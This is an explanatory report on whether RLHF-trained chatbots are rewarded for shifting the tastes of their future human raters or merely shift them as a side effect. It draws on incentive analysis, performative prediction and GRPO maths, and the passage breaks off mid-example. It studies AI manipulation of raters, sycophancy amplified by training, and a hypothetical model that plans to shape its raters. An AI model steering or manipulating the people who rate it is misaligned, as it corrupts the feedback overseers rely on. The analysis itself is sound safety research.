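# Are AI models rewarded for changing the taste of future raters, or is the change a side effect?

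## How raters, models and successive model generations affect one another

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Chatbot developers use it for qualities such as clarity and tact, which nobody can write down as a formula but most people recognise when they compare two answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with much of ChatGPT's early success. It is now one of several kinds of training that a language model goes through after learning to predict text.

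Raters also use chatbots, and someone who rates the newest model may have spent a year using an older one. If the older model changed what that person likes, the newest model learns from ratings that reflect the change. The change might be only a side effect of releasing a popular product. Training might also reward it, in which case models could learn to change the taste of their future raters.

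A rater here is anyone whose judgement of outputs helps to train or choose models, whether a paid annotator or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. Rater taste is what raters tend to approve of when they judge the same outputs.

### From ratings to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The method is old by the standards of the field, but later methods build on it, and companies now publish far less about their own. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model it had trained only to continue text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each of roughly 33,000 prompts.

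Rankings alone are too few to steer the rest of the training, which in this case ran through 256,000 further responses. OpenAI therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to stand in for the contractors. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its training pushes the numbers towards values that predict people's choices, according to the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

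where x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that about 73% of choices will go to the higher-scoring response, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so a score has no meaning on its own.

A reward model roughly summarizes what certain people preferred at a certain time. Pairs of InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on the others'. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the new contractors' choices, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on, so they generalized fairly well to new people. But these raters disagreed so often that a small change in their taste would be hard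 to spot in the ratings.

The last stage trains the policy. In reinforcement learning a policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions, and for a chatbot it is the language model itself, seen as a set of probabilities over possible responses to a prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In simplified form, training looks for the policy that maximises

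average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is a statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets its weight. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. Without the penalty, training tends to produce responses that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

An episode is the stretch of interaction over which reward is added up and credited to the model's actions. For InstructGPT, an episode was one prompt and one response, and it ended once the response was rewarded. Lambert describes this as the usual arrangement for RLHF and contrasts it with textbook reinforcement learning, where actions change the next situation, as when a thermostat switches on the heater and the room gets warmer. In standard RLHF, the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model just wrote.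 Developers can also treat a conversation of several turns as one longer episode.

### From one model to the next

Ouyang and colleagues noted that a developer can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the best current policy, fitting a new reward model to them and training a new policy. Most of their own comparisons, however, came from models at the earlier imitation stage. Anthropic took the idea further in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), under the name "iterated online RLHF". According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both Anthropic and Meta, in its work on Llama 2, typically repeated the cycle weekly, each time giving the new model to crowdworkers. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, leading models go through many such rounds.

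Models differ in phrasing and layout, and a model learns most from comparisons between responses that it or a closely related model produced. Developers therefore prefer to collect ratings on their own recent models. As a side effect, annotators spend their working hours reading output from the same line of models they are helping to train.

These weekly rounds expose only the annotators to the model, while a public release exposes the public, including people who will later become annotators. This report therefore reserves "model generation" for one released model in a series, each trained on ratings gathered after the earlier ones were in use.

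Users also act as raters between releases. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses to the same question and asks them to pick one, which Cai and Li call comparison mode in *Users as Annotators* (2025). They point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that a company has little control over how carefully users choose. Some products use these choices for training, and others use them only for evaluation. Users' questions can also influence training. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from people trying an earlier version, so the earlier model had some influence on what its successor was trained on.

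Developers now use language models as well as people to compare responses. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest systems is not public, but that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. At least part of the feedback loop therefore still depends on human taste.

### A taste for bullet points

Suppose a company releases a chatbot that answers most questions with short headings and bulleted lists. Raters use it for a year and come to find this layout normal. When shown a plain paragraph and a bulleted version of the same content, they now choose the bullets more often than they would have before the release. The company trains a new reward model on their ratings, the reward model gives bulleted answers a higher score, and the next chatbot uses even more bullets. Did any step in making the first chatbot reward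 it for shifting raters' preferences toward bullets?

The first model probably used bullets because its raters already liked them. Lambert prints two answers to the same question from Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The version without preference training replied in four paragraphs of prose. After preference training, the answer contained similar information in numbered points and lists under bold labels. Training on preferences can evidently reward a style that raters favour. The example of the chatbot and its successor is about a different question, whether a model is rewarded for making raters favour the style more than they used to.

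The change in the example is drift, meaning a change in rater taste from one model generation to the next, whatever its cause.

### Why ratings change between generations

If bulleted answers won 55% of comparisons when the company trained the first model and 65% when it trained the second, the company could not conclude from these figures that its chatbot had changed anyone's taste.

The same people may now judge differently. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the statistical term concept shift for this kind of change in news recommendation, where a given user's interest in some kind of content changes. The equivalent here would be an annotator who used to pick the paragraph and now picks the list. A year of using the chatbot could have this effect, but so could the work of rating. Lambert lists as an open question how repetitive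 labelling shifts a person's preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress on the job may change what annotators reward. They also suggest that raters who work under the same conditions may all shift in the same direction, so averaging over many of them would not remove the effect. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not yet shown that the effect occurs.

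The people doing the rating may also be different, which Krueger and colleagues call covariate shift. A company may change its supplier of annotators, for example. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. A team from elsewhere might well have preferred different layouts. The model can also cause this kind of shift if people who dislike bulleted answers stop using the product and their votes disappear from the data. Krueger and colleagues give the similar example of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away.

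Even the care that raters take can move the figures. Cai and Li model a user's choice with the formula

P(user picks A) = ½ + η × (p − ½)

where p is the share of all people who prefer response A, and η runs from 0 for a user who clicks at random to 1 for a fully attentive one. If 80% of people prefer the bulleted answer, fully attentive users will pick it 80% of the time, and users with an η of one half only 65% of the time. A company that recruited more attentive raters would see support for bullets rise by up to 15 points although nobody's taste had changed. Replacing some human raters with an AI judge could have a similar result. In examples from *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), GPT-4 ranked one response below another, then ranked it above once the text of the weaker response appeared in bold or as a list.

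The instructions to annotators change as well. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs throughout the project. Their contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could follow the instructions both times and give opposite verdicts on the same two answers. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public collection of human comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, tell annotators to prefer the better-formatted response when a prompt asks for no particular format, and give a suitable table as an example of good formatting. If a company adopted such a rule between two generations, well-formatted answers would immediately win more often, whatever the annotators themselves thought of them.

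Finally, tastes can change for reasons unrelated to the model. People who read mostly on their phones may grow impatient with long paragraphs, with or without the chatbot. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this kind of outside change with a crash-prediction system that is trained on summer data and then encounters snow. They reserve the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a system's input data that the system itself has caused. A rival company's chatbot may well teach people to like bullet points, but that is also an outside change, because the first model in the example did not cause it.

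Several of these things will usually happen at once, but only the part of the change that the earlier model caused matters when asking whether it was rewarded for the change. The model may have caused that part by changing people's minds, by attracting people or driving them away, or both.

### Where credit could come in

Training and selection offer three places at which a model could receive credit for such an effect.

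- **Parameter updates.** During a training run, each update makes some behaviours more likely and others less so, according to the rewards that followed them.
- **Continual training on user feedback.** After release, a developer can go on training the model on the reactions of the people who use it, and OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal.
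- **Developers' choice between models.** Developers compare finished candidates and keep some of them, partly on the strength of trials in which, at OpenAI, a small number of users try a candidate before its general release.

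## What separates being rewarded for changing raters from changing them by accident

The chatbot in the example changed its raters' taste, and its successor won more comparisons because of it. That alone does not show that the first chatbot was rewarded for the change. A learner can cause auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), meaning a change in its own future data, without being rewarded for it. Sometimes causing that shift is the purpose of the product. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. The driver brakes and avoids the crash, so the warning makes its own prediction false, and nobody would want to prevent this shift.

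### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three easily confused claims about incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if the learner would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

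A news recommender might be scored on how accurately it predicts readers' clicks. If some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, it has an incentive to drive away the difficult ones, because that would raise its accuracy. A training method that optimizes only for the current click ignores who will still be reading next month, which can keep the incentive hidden. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not act on it, because working out which articles drive people away may be too hard or another way of raising accuracy may work better.

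Developers often hide incentives from a model without removing them. For example, a model would do better on its final test if it had memorised the answers, so developers keep the test questions out of the training data, but a leak would reveal the incentive. Similarly, a change in the training method can reveal an incentive to change raters even if the definition of the score stays the same, as happened when Krueger and colleagues added an outer training loop to simple learners.

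A difficulty with their definition of pursuit is that a learner counts as pursuing an incentive whenever it performs the behaviour in question, whatever the reason. Suppose a chatbot uses bullet points because today's raters like them, and the bullet points also shift taste in its favour. Read literally, the definition would count the chatbot as pursuing an incentive to change taste, even if the change had nothing to do with why it learned to use them.

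### Tracing the route from output to score

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) address this by asking how an output affects the score. They draw a causal influence diagram, a chart in which arrows run from a decision to the things it affects and on to a score, called the utility. In their main example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts influence a user's opinions, and the user's clicks depend on both. The diagram therefore has two paths from posts to clicks, one direct and one through opinions.

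If influencing some variable makes a difference to the score, the system has what they call an instrumental control incentive on that variable. Let X be the variable, here rater taste, and U the score. The incentive exists if, for every policy that maximises the expected score, there is some alternative output d such that

E[U, with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U]

where E stands for the expected value. On the left, the system still produces its best output, but taste takes the value it would have had after a different one. Any gap between the two sides must come from the route through taste.

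Suppose a model must choose either prose or bullets and use that style in 200 comparisons. Raters currently prefer prose, but they will come to like bullets if they see them in the first 100 comparisons.

| Style | Wins in first 100 | Wins in next 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Bullets | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| Bullets, if taste had stayed as it was | 45 | 45 | 90 |

If the score covers all 200 comparisons, bullets are the best choice, with 115 wins. They would win only 90 if taste stayed the same, so the other 25 wins come from changing it, and there is an incentive to do so. If the score covers only the first 100 comparisons, prose is the best choice, with 55 wins. Later changes in taste can't affect that number, so there is no incentive to cause them.

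Their definition leaves out side effects. If a variable has no influence on the score, there is no incentive to control it, even if every optimal policy changes it in the same way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, under which there is an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences different from what they would have become had the system done nothing. A popular style that happened to change taste could meet this definition even if the new taste never affected the score. The definition is a sensible way to look for unwanted influence, but it does not separate rewarded influence from side effects.

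A system must also be able to affect a variable before it can have an incentive to control it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) includes this requirement because an incentive should help predict behaviour. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no move that causes it. Similarly, a chatbot might score better with less attentive raters, but it has no incentive to control their attention unless its answers can make them less attentive.

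The diagrams can also help designers remove an incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the score, as long as the predictions are about the original user. If the predictor accounts for the effect of posts the user has already read, the changed opinions affect the score again.

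A diagram shows where an incentive can arise, but not how strong it is or whether a particular learner will find it. Whoever draws the diagram also has to know the causal relationships already. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour only imperfectly and assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. If the score were a company's success over ten years of chatbot releases, the diagram would almost certainly contain a route through public taste, but that would not mean any step in training used it.

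### Four conditions for a rewarded change

The two approaches can be combined into one test. A change in rater taste is under optimization pressure only if all four of these statements are true:

1. The model's behaviour changes taste.
2. The changed taste raises a score.
3. Training or selection credits that score to the parameters or the model that caused the change.
4. Training or selection compares alternatives that differ in this respect.

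Statements 1 and 2 describe the route through taste in the causal diagram. If both are true, there is an incentive to change raters' taste. Statements 3 and 4 describe whether the learning process can respond to that incentive. Even if all four are true, a model may never learn to change raters' taste, because other pressures may be stronger.

Raters' tastes may change for outside reasons even if the model has no effect on them, and the next chatbot will adapt to that change. The right comparison is therefore between what raters prefer now and what they would have preferred had the model never existed, which is much harder to find out than what they preferred before its release.

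A model may also change raters' taste without gaining from it. After a year of bulleted answers, raters may be tired of them and rate them lower. Whether a change is rewarded also depends on how the developer collects ratings. Suppose friendly answers make users more generous, so they click thumbs-up more often on everything. A score that counts thumbs-up clicks would rise, but a score based on choices between two answers would not, because both answers benefit equally.

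In the original chatbot example, the first model was not rewarded for changing raters' taste, because the company had finished training it by the time raters came to like bullets. The company used their new ratings to train the next model, which benefited from a change it had not caused. Any rival chatbot that used bullets would have benefited too. The first model could have been rewarded for the change if the company had kept updating its parameters on ratings from the people it had influenced.

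Finally, a change in taste may not affect which model a company selects. The company might release a single model and measure its rising popularity, but neither update it nor compare it with anything else. The model would have earned its higher score, but the score would affect no decision. Having several candidates makes no difference if they all shift taste by the same amount, since a gain of five points for each leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranking also stays the same if all the candidates face the same raters and use the same style, because a taste that one of them has created helps the others equally.

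### What biologists say about traits and their by-products

Evolutionary biologists have a similar problem when a trait becomes common, because it may have spread through its own effects or because it accompanied another trait that was favoured. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls by size. The balls start at the top, and only the smallest fit through the holes in every layer and reach the bottom. Suppose the smallest balls are all green. Shaking the toy then results in selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones, because the same balls would have reached the bottom if they had been painted red.

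When training rewards bullet points because current raters like them, it selects for being liked now. If bullet points also shift raters' taste, training has selected a style that shifts taste, but not because it shifts taste. One could check this with the toy by adding some small red balls. The equivalent test for chatbots would use two styles that raters like equally today, only one of which changes what they will like later. If training favours neither, the change in taste is a side effect.

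The biologist Richard Dawkins drew a similar distinction for the effects that organisms have on their surroundings. He used the term "extended phenotype" for effects of genes outside the body, such as a beaver's dam. As *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction* (Laland and Sterelny, 2006) presents his account, these effects work in the same way as ordinary bodily traits, by changing how well the genes responsible for them replicate. Genes for building dams replaced their alternatives because the dams helped the beavers that carried those genes. An effect that doesn't change how well the genes responsible for it replicate is a by-product. A change in rater taste would resemble the dam only if it benefited whatever produced it and helped it replace alternatives that didn't produce the change, which is also what statements 3 and 4 require.

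Laland and Sterelny reply that this leaves out an important part of evolution. A dam also alters the flow of nutrients and the mix of plants around the lake, which changes which other traits are useful to a beaver. Beaver families often maintain a dam for decades, so later generations inherit an altered environment as well as genes. Biologists who study this process call it niche construction, and argue that it shapes evolution even where no gene for it exists.

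Their clearest example is dairy farming, which spread through culture. Milk makes most adults ill because they cannot break down the sugar lactose. In a mathematical model by Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza, genes for digesting lactose could become common within about 300 generations, provided that the children of milk drinkers reliably became milk drinkers too. Researchers who later compared societies concluded that dairy farming had spread before the genes did. Dairy farming therefore changed which genes natural selection favoured, even though natural selection had not produced it.

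A series of chatbots could develop in the same way, until after a few generations models and raters suit each other very well. A close match is therefore poor evidence that training ever rewarded a model for changing raters. Laland and Sterelny are right that a by-product can steer what comes after it. But Dawkins's narrower test is whether the by-product explains why the behaviour that caused it exists, and that is what matters for reward.

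A by-product can sometimes help spread the trait that causes it. Laland and Sterelny cite theoretical work by Silver and Di Paolo in which a trait that alters the environment spreads through a whole population because the altered environment favours a second trait, and organisms with the second trait tend to carry the first. A developer who builds each chatbot from the parameters of the last could produce a similar link, because the next model would inherit both the tendency that changed raters and the style that benefits from the change. But a competitor's chatbot that uses bullet points and serves the same public would gain just as much from the new taste without having helped create it. The analogy is also loose because successful genes leave more copies of themselves, whereas a successful chatbot passes on only what its developer decides to reuse.

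### Some hard cases

If raters already like a style, an incentive to change their taste may not affect what the chatbot does. If the table instead showed bullets winning 60 of the first 100 comparisons and 70 of the next 100, bullets would be the best choice whether the score covered the first 100 or all 200. With the score that covers all 200, ten of the wins come from the change in taste, so the chatbot has an incentive to change it, but it behaves exactly as it would without one. Nobody could tell from the chatbot's answers which score the developer used. They would need to know how the developer computed it, or find a case in which pleasing raters now and pleasing them later require different answers.

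**A model that plans to shape its raters.** Language models learn from text that includes a good deal of advertising and political campaigning, so one might well plan to make raters fonder of its style, and carry out the plan. If no update or selection step has ever favoured the model for the effects of such plans, the change is a side effect in the sense used here, even though it was planned. The plan would have some other source, perhaps the text the model learned from or training on another persuasive task. A training process could also favour a model for changing raters although the model has no plan to do so, just as natural selection favoured dam-building in beavers that don't understand evolution. An unrewarded plan can become a rewarded one if it works and the developer then trains the same model further on ratings from the people it has influenced.

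Suppose a company thinks its users are too easily impressed by long answers and wants them to prefer short ones with sources. If it releases a chatbot that writes this way and hopes users' taste will change, any change is still a side effect as far as training is concerned. If it instead tries several chatbots on separate groups of users and keeps the one whose users end up most preferring short, sourced answers, it has deliberately met all four conditions. This would not be gaming, because changing taste is the task the company has set. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to offer an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

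A chatbot might change its raters' taste with a good argument. It might explain that bullets often hide how one step of an argument leads to the next, and its raters might agree and start to choose paragraphs. Krueger and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, but the four conditions can still hold in such cases. If the new preference raises the chatbot's score and the credit reaches the chatbot, training rewards it for persuading people, and would reward a misleading argument equally if it persuaded as many. The test therefore identifies what training rewards, but not whether the change is good. Carroll and colleagues reach a similar view from a formal example in which an AI system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. They found that the influence could look desirable in a different story with the same mathematical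 structure.

### Whether the distinction matters

If raters have come to prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the models trained on their ratings will be worse, whether or not anything rewarded the change. Side effects can also be very large. Laland and Sterelny mention the rise in atmospheric oxygen, a by-product of photosynthesis in bacteria. But whether the change was rewarded affects what we should expect to happen next and what a developer should do about it.

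A side effect can push taste in any direction, including one that lowers the model's score, as when raters grow tired of bullets. Optimization pressure favours changes that raise the score, so it should tend to move taste towards whatever the model can most easily satisfy. A move in that direction is only weak evidence of pressure, since people may come to like what they see often even if the model was never rewarded for changing their taste. Stronger evidence would be a model losing approval now in a way that gains it more later, as the bulleted model does in the table when it gets 45 wins instead of 55.

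Rewarded influence and side effects should also grow differently as models improve. The size of a side effect depends mainly on how many people use a model and how strongly its answers affect them. Rewarded influence also depends on how well the learner can discover what changes people, so it may be absent in weak learners and appear in stronger ones. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that an outer training loop increased the shift in users only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. The difference would be harder to see with real chatbots, because better models attract more users and may be more persuasive, which would also increase side effects.

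The distinction matters most in practice when choosing a remedy. If drift is a side effect, a developer can recruit raters who have seen less of the model, or vary the style of its answers. Changing how training assigns credit would achieve little, because training was not rewarding the drift. If training does reward it, a rule against one method of influencing raters leaves every other method still rewarded. It is then better to stop training from crediting the model for changes in its raters. For Krueger and colleagues, the main attraction of managing incentives is that a developer can discourage a whole class of strategies without knowing in advance what they are.

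Removing that route does not protect raters' existing taste. As Krueger and colleagues note, a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. It will still change them whenever the highest-scoring answers happen to have that effect. A developer could reward the model for keeping raters' taste as it is, but that would give the model a reason to withhold good arguments as well as bad ones.

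## What a training update can and cannot reward when raters change

A shop that raises its prices earns more on each sale but loses some customers. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) uses pricing as an example of a decision that changes the data it is based on. Suppose that a profit margin of m dollars leads to 10 − m sales a day, so the daily profit is m × (10 − m). At a margin of $3, the shop makes seven sales a day. If it raises the margin slightly from there, it gains $7 per dollar of increase from the customers who stay and loses $3 per dollar of increase from those who leave.

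These effects balance at a margin of $5, where profit peaks at $25 a day. A shop that treated its latest sales figures as fixed would count only the extra money from existing customers, so it would keep raising its margin until it reached $10 and had no sales.

A developer who trains a chatbot on collected ratings adjusts its answers to suit the current raters. The calculation again leaves out how the new answers will change those raters.

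### The two parts of the derivative

Let θ stand for the chatbot's parameters, and T(θ) for the taste of the rater population that those parameters produce once people have used the chatbot. The deployed chatbot's score is then

S(θ) = F(θ, T(θ))

where F gives the score for any combination of model and raters. The parameters appear twice because they affect both the answers and the people who judge them. By the chain rule of calculus, the score changes with the parameters at the rate

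dS/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + ∂F/∂T × dT/dθ

The direct term, ∂F/∂θ, is the effect on the score of changing the answers while the raters stay the same. The taste term, ∂F/∂T × dT/dθ, is the effect of taste on the score times the effect of the parameters on taste. For the shop at a margin of $3, the direct term is 7 and the equivalent of the taste term is −3.

A non-zero taste term means there is an incentive to change raters' taste, but a training update responds to that incentive only if the update includes the term.

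Ordinary training on collected ratings includes only the direct term. The ratings reflect people's taste at the time they give them. A developer can use them to estimate how the same people would judge different answers, but not how people would judge answers after a year with a different chatbot. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of learning systems that change their own data, makes the general point that data from one deployed model usually give no information about how another would perform after its own release.

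The direct term can still have strong and unwelcome effects. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study why language models often agree with users who are wrong. They show that whether training makes agreement more or less common depends on how agreement and the learned reward vary together among the starting model's responses. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than the others. An existing bias among raters is enough to produce this increase, even if their taste never changes.

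### Why a frozen reward model cuts the credit path

While OpenAI trained the InstructGPT policy, the reward model stayed fixed. In a run like this, the score depends only on the prompt and the response. If raters came to prefer bullet points during the run, a bulleted answer would still get the same score as before. So the effect of current taste on the score, ∂F/∂T, is zero throughout the run, which makes the whole taste term zero. A change in taste therefore has no credit path, meaning no route by which it could raise the score of the parameters that caused it.

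A frozen reward model can still reflect earlier influence on raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace how a systematic shift in annotators' preferences could enter the learned reward and change the odds of one response over another. A policy trained on that reward would learn to match the changed preferences, whatever caused the shift.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends repeated rounds of data collection because a policy may come to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Each round also brings the reward model up to date with annotators' current taste. Suppose one week's model gives annotators a liking for bullets, and the following week's reward model reflects it. The new update favours whichever responses now score best. It doesn't compare the annotators' taste with what it would have been if they had seen a different model the week before, so it still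 leaves out the taste term.

### When approval rises for every response

Some training methods compare several responses to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method from 2024, the policy writes a group of responses and the update depends on how each compares with the others. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) gives the standard formula for a response's advantage, the number that determines how strongly the update favours it:

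advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

(In practice, developers add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.) If two responses have rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so their advantages are −1 and +1. If raters become more generous and both rewards rise by 0.3, to 0.5 and 0.7, the mean rises to 0.6 but the standard deviation stays at 0.1. The advantages are therefore unchanged, and so is the update.

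A general rise in generosity therefore has no more effect here than on choices between two answers. Even without the subtraction, a rise shared by all responses would cancel out on average, because it would push up the probability of every response and probabilities must add up to one. Subtracting the group mean makes the cancellation exact within each group. Hamaguchi and colleagues use a similar subtraction in their method and show that it reduces random variation without changing the expected gradient.

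A change in taste alters the update if it favours some responses over others. Suppose a group contains a weak prose answer with a reward of 0.2, a good prose answer with 0.4 and a bulleted answer with 0.3. Their advantages are about −1.22, +1.22 and 0. If raters come to like bullets and the bulleted answer's reward rises to 0.6, its advantage rises to +1.22 and the good prose answer's falls to 0. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which one reward rises so far that the other responses' advantages become almost equal. In both cases, the update rewards the policy only for using a style that raters now like.

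The cancellation depends on comparing responses that the same raters judged at the same time. A developer might instead pool thumbs-up clicks from two model generations and fit one reward model to all of them. If the later generation used more bullets and its users rated everything more generously, the reward model could wrongly attribute the higher ratings to the bullets. Training would then favour bullets, whether or not they had caused the general rise in generosity.

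### Repeated retraining

The general theory of models that change their own data began with *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021). In one of their examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ, and measure the model by its average loss on those data, where lower is better.

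The usual response to changing data is to retrain. At each step the developer finds the best model for the data that the last one produced:

next θ = the θ that minimises average loss on D(current θ)

If this process settles, it reaches a performatively stable model, which has the lowest loss on the data it produced. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it would produce. The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast.

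Suppose a coin would land heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A forecaster who starts at 50% and retrains after every batch of tosses will predict 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and approach 75%. At 75% the forecast is correct, so retraining no longer changes it. However, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which outweighs the loss in accuracy and reduces the average error from 0.1875 to about 0.183. Retraining doesn't lead to this forecast, because on tosses made after a forecast of 75%, 83% has a higher average error than 75%.

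Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe these as two ways to be good at prediction. If φ is the current model and θ a possible replacement, then

loss of θ on D(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

The part before the bracket measures how well θ suits current conditions, and they call improving it learning. The bracket measures what θ gains or loses by changing those conditions, and they call exploiting it steering. Retraining involves only learning, although the retrained model may change the conditions a great deal.

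Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε is how far the data can move per unit of change in the parameters, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so a value of one half would at least halve it. If people react too strongly, retraining may never converge. In one of the paper's examples the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, and the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 for ever.

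With a further assumption about the loss, the distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most a constant times ε/γ. So when a model's effect on the data is weak, retraining that ignores this effect can still end up close to the optimal model. These guarantees don't directly apply to chatbots, because they require a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which large neural networks don't have. The distinction between learning and steering doesn't depend on this assumption. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse a version of retraining that takes one small gradient step at a time, as neural network training does, and this version also uses only the direct term.

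### Methods that estimate the missing term

A developer who wanted to include the effect on the data would have to measure it. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) proposes a method called performative gradient descent. The developer first makes a few ordinary updates, deploying the model after each and recording how the data change. Comparing the changes in the data with those in the parameters gives an estimate of dT/dθ, or its equivalent for other kinds of data. Later updates use both terms. In one simple example with the same structure as the shop, ordinary gradient steps can settle only at twice the optimal value, while performative gradient descent finds the optimum.

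These methods are hard to use because they need many deployments. Izzo and colleagues' method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, or its estimate will mostly fit noise. Hamaguchi and colleagues remove several restrictive assumptions, but their main algorithm deploys two slightly altered models for every parameter at each update, one with the parameter raised and one with it lowered. For a chatbot with a billion parameters, that would require two billion trial releases per update, each lasting long enough to affect people's taste. They also offer a variant that needs fewer samples.

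An accurate model of how people react could replace most of these trials. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) describes the data as an original distribution that the deployed model changes, and calculates the gradient through that description. A developer with a good simulation of how raters' taste develops could do something similar, which would train the chatbot to change their taste.

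Ordinary updates are very unlikely to include the taste term by accident, because estimating it requires so much deliberate measurement. Comparing whole models requires far less measurement, with one result per model instead of one per parameter. An outer loop that keeps the more successful training runs, or a developer who chooses between finished chatbots, can therefore reward effects on raters that no gradient update includes.

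### Raters who remember earlier models

In the original theory, deploying the same model twice produces the same data twice. But human taste also depends on past experience. Someone who has used chatbots that answer in bullet points for three years may react differently to a new chatbot than someone who has never seen one. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) accounts for this kind of dependence by making the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model.

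In one of their examples, the population after each release is a mixture:

new population = (1 − δ) × old population + δ × full response to the current model

When δ is one half, the influence of every earlier model halves with each release. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining still converges to a stable combination of model and population if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now also limits how strongly the old population affects the new one. This is stricter than the condition without memory, which allows any ε below 1 when β and γ are equal. For that same case with memory, they give an example in which retraining diverges for any ε above one half.

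Memory also makes "optimal" harder to define, because a model's score depends on which models came before it. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model as the one that would have the lowest loss once the population stopped changing, if the developer kept it in use until then. A chatbot could be optimal in this sense and still get poor ratings for its first few years.

### An illustration with style and taste

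A small invented example shows how large the difference can become. Let x be the amount of formatting a chatbot uses and t the amount raters like best. Plain paragraphs are 0, and the chatbot's default style before preference training is 1. Raters' approval is

−(x − t)² + b × t

so they approve most, for a given taste, when the style matches it. The number b describes whether people with a taste for formatting are easier or harder to please in general. If b is positive, raters become more generous as their taste for formatting grows, and if b is negative they become more critical.

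As in RLHF, training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, here 0.25(x − 1)². *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which applies GRPO to questions about videos, describes such a penalty as a way to limit drift in the policy, but in this example a similar penalty leads to drift in the raters.

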